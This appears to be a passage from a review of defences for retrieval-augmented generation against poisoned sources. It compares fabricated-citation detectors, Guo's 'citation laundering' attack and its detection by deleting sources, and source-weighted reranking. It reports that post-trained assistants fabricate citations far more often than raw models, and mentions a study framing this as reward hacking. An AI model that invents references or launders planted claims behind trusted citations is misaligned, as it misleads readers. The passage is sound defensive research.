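| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 6% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 12% | 39% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 27% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 45% | 28% |
| CiteAudit | Yuan and colleagues | 5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yuan and colleagues | 25% | 14% |
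| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yuan and colleagues | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | Yuan and colleagues | 22% | 48% |
| GPTZero | Yuan and colleagues | 28% | 47% |

CiteAudit's result is by far the best, but it comes from its own developers. They also count a real work with a wrong author or venue as fake, so the miss rates include these errors as well as invented works. The general-purpose models in the table are no longer the latest, and Yuan and colleagues found that such models did not reliably search for a reference even when told to.

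Messy references seem to cause many of the false alarms. GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the sound references taken from real papers, but none of the 3,586 in a second test that used clean database records. CiteCheck labelled 88.9% of its test references correctly, but 85% of the references in its benchmark lead to the preprint server arXiv, where papers are easy to look up. Fabrications that closely resemble one real paper are harder to catch, and they account for the few misses that Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) report for their own tool in *Hallucination Detector*.

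*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) shows how much citation checking depends on extracting the text properly. An automated check of 5,514 citations in AI survey papers classed 939 (17%) as "phantoms". İlter attributes 78.5% of those to garbled text from PDF files, and only 48 had no recognisable match. This split is approximate because it relies on a similarity cut-off, not on someone reading each reference. İlter later gave the paper a more cautious title, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

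Another 32.3% of İlter's citations remained undecided, partly because databases often leave out technical reports, code and blog posts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in an audit of 111 million references. The first search failed to match 4.9% of them. Excluding non-academic sources and extracting titles again reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, before a final search of Google Scholar.

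None of these results includes separate error rates for books, old works or internal documents. CiteCheck's benchmark contains nothing from before 2007, and only 40 of its 982 references are to anything other than research papers. No public database lists a company's own test reports, so every reference to one will come back as "not found". The company would have to check those references against its own register of documents.

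A checker can also fail when its search tools fail. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a language model with web search to judge references, and the model stopped confirming some real works when its searches got worse. A checker should therefore record "could not check" separately from "not found".

### Reading the cited work

A citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim passes every step before the last. Zhao and colleagues consider such citations more common than invented titles and harder to detect, and say that reliable methods are still under development. In the last step, the checker has to obtain the full text, which may be behind a paywall, find the relevant passage and judge whether it implies the claim.

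*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) tested this kind of check on the citations that a RAG system adds to its answers. A separate language model judged whether each cited passage supported the sentence that cited it. It rejected 59% of the citations in answers that nobody had attacked. Many of the errors involved sentences that only stated where information came from, so the judge had no factual claim to test. The false-positive rate may be higher or lower for references inside documents, but a rate anywhere near 59% would make automatic rejection impractical.

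A claim can be false even if the cited work exists, matches the details in the citation and supports the claim, because an attacker may have written that work too.

### Fabricated references in honest documents

Many authors now use language models to find sources, and the models sometimes invent them. Naboulsi compared raw language models with the same models after post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. The share of fabrications was 4.8% in the raw models and 56.7% in the post-trained ones, and asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models. A third of the questions had no correct citation, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Authors can avoid part of the problem by exporting references straight from a database. In Szeider's *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), no references exported this way had corrupted details,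 compared with 6.7% when a model relied on web search alone.

Reviewers miss some fabricated references. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem found at least two likely fabricated references in about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. At computational linguistics conferences, the number of papers with such references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, according to *HalluCitation Matters* (2026).

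Estimates of the share of fabricated references vary widely. Zhao and colleagues put it at 0.21% to 1.91% in August 2025, depending on the collection, and found that most affected papers contain only a few. An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, which Badalova and Mayr summarise, found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million biomedical references, or roughly 0.004%. The audit covered a longer period and checked only references with an identifier, which probably excluded many fabricated ones.

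These references make it harder to find planted ones. Suppose a knowledge base holds 10,000 unpoisoned papers with 40 references each, and 0.3% of those references are fabricated. Someone then adds ten poisoned documents with two fabricated citations each. At CiteAudit's error rates, checking every citation would flag the following.

| Flagged references | Number |
|---|---|
| Fabricated, in poisoned documents | 19 |
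| Fabricated, in honest papers | about 1,140 |
| Genuine, flagged by mistake | about 20,600 |

Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be in a poisoned document. If every genuine reference had the same independent chance of a false alarm, about 88% of the honest papers would get at least one, so a rule that blocked any document with a flagged reference would block most of the knowledge base. Even a checker that made no mistakes would flag 1,200 references in honest papers and only 20 in poisoned documents.

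The head of publication ethics at PLOS said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* that the publisher does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, which requires intent. A RAG system can likewise keep a document whose citation fails the check, but give its claim no extra weight for that citation.

### Counting shared references

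Grouping near-copies lets a system count them as one source, but it misses documents that repeat a claim in different words. Shared citations may still connect those documents. Suppose five web pages say that a drug works when taken once a day. Three cite a paper by Harlan and Voss that nobody can find, and the other two cite separate real trials. The five pages rely on at most three sources, and only two of those can be traced.

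To count sources this way, software has to recognise the same reference even when the year is different or the title is shortened. Shared mistakes can help with this. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, describes a study by Simkin and Roychowdhury in which one misprinted citation appeared 78 times, presumably because authors had copied it from one another. The count should include only references attached to the claim being checked, since legitimate papers in one field often cite the same well-known works. An attacker could defeat the grouping by inventing a different reference for each page, but all of them would still fail the lookup.

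The studies of reference checkers and duplicate filters described so far give no error rates for such a count because they did not test it. Zhao and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule. When their databases did not list a title, they accepted it as real if Google Scholar consistently showed that several papers had cited it. This rule keeps genuine works that the databases missed, but it could also accept a fabricated reference that enough documents repeat. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations in other papers, so this risk is increasing.

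### When the system cites the wrong source

A RAG system's own citations can mislead readers even if every reference inside the documents is sound. Guo studied "citation laundering", in which one planted source leads the model to a false answer, but the answer cites a trusted source that does not support it. A reader who sees the trusted name may not check further.

To find out which source produced an answer, Guo deletes each source in turn and measures how much the model's answer probabilities change. The influence of source i is

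Δᵢ = KL(p(answer | all sources) ‖ p(answer | all sources except i)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The calculation ignores the citation markers themselves. If the answer cites source b, the causal citation gap is

max Δᵢ − Δ_b.

The gap is zero when the cited source had the most influence, and positive when another source had more.

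Guo defines the nominal laundering rate as the share of questions for which the model gives the attacker's answer and cites a trusted source that does not support it. The causal rate counts only the cases in which the planted source also influenced the answer most. On 100 questions with a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the attack raised the share of answers containing the false claim from 1% to 68%. The nominal rate was 13% and the causal rate 5%, because in seven of the 13 cases the cited source had the most influence even though it did not support the answer. Across six models, the nominal rate for the same attack ranged from 0% to 64%. The model at 0% hardly ever cited sources, which left readers almost nothing to check.

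The defence flags an answer when its gap exceeds a threshold set on clean answers. It then removes the most influential source and has the model answer again. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Attack | Laundered answers detected | Nominal rate before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 46% | 13% / 7% |
| Planted text containing an instruction | 77% | 13% / 3% |
| Main attack, adapted to the defence | 43% | 21% / 12% |

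The false-positive rate was 15% for the main attack and 6% for the attack with an instruction. The defence did worse on models that cite sources often, because their gaps were already large on clean answers. It caught no attacks when the threshold was set high enough to allow for this, and a threshold of zero gave false-positive rates of 28% to 45%.

The full check also needs one extra run of the model for each source and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Flooding could weaken both this check and the Cordon-MAS audit, because deleting one of several near-copies barely changes the answer. Guo tested only one planted source, and acknowledges that deleting sources one at a time works less well when several produce the answer together.

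### Scoring where a text came from

A system can also ignore what a document cites and score its publisher instead. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × λ(source type).

They set λ by hand, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

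They tried this on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which were planted. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of planted ones fell only from 32% to 28%. The planted share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. This small drop came in a test that favoured the method, because the planted documents carried labels with low weights. Planted documents with labels that falsely marked them as trustworthy were harder to keep out.

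This formula penalizes new sources whether or not they are honest. A document from an unknown publisher with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.28, slightly below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.30. Bringing the weights closer together would be fairer to new sources, but in a test on four of the questions it removed most of the improvement in relevance.

Compromised sources are a worse problem, because they keep the high weight given to the site's real owner. Under these weights, a scam phone number on a hacked government page, like those in the Dark Sourcery campaign, would score 0.72 with a similarity of 0.80. If the system classed the airline's own support page as an organisation's report, it would score at most 0.70, even with a perfect match to the question.
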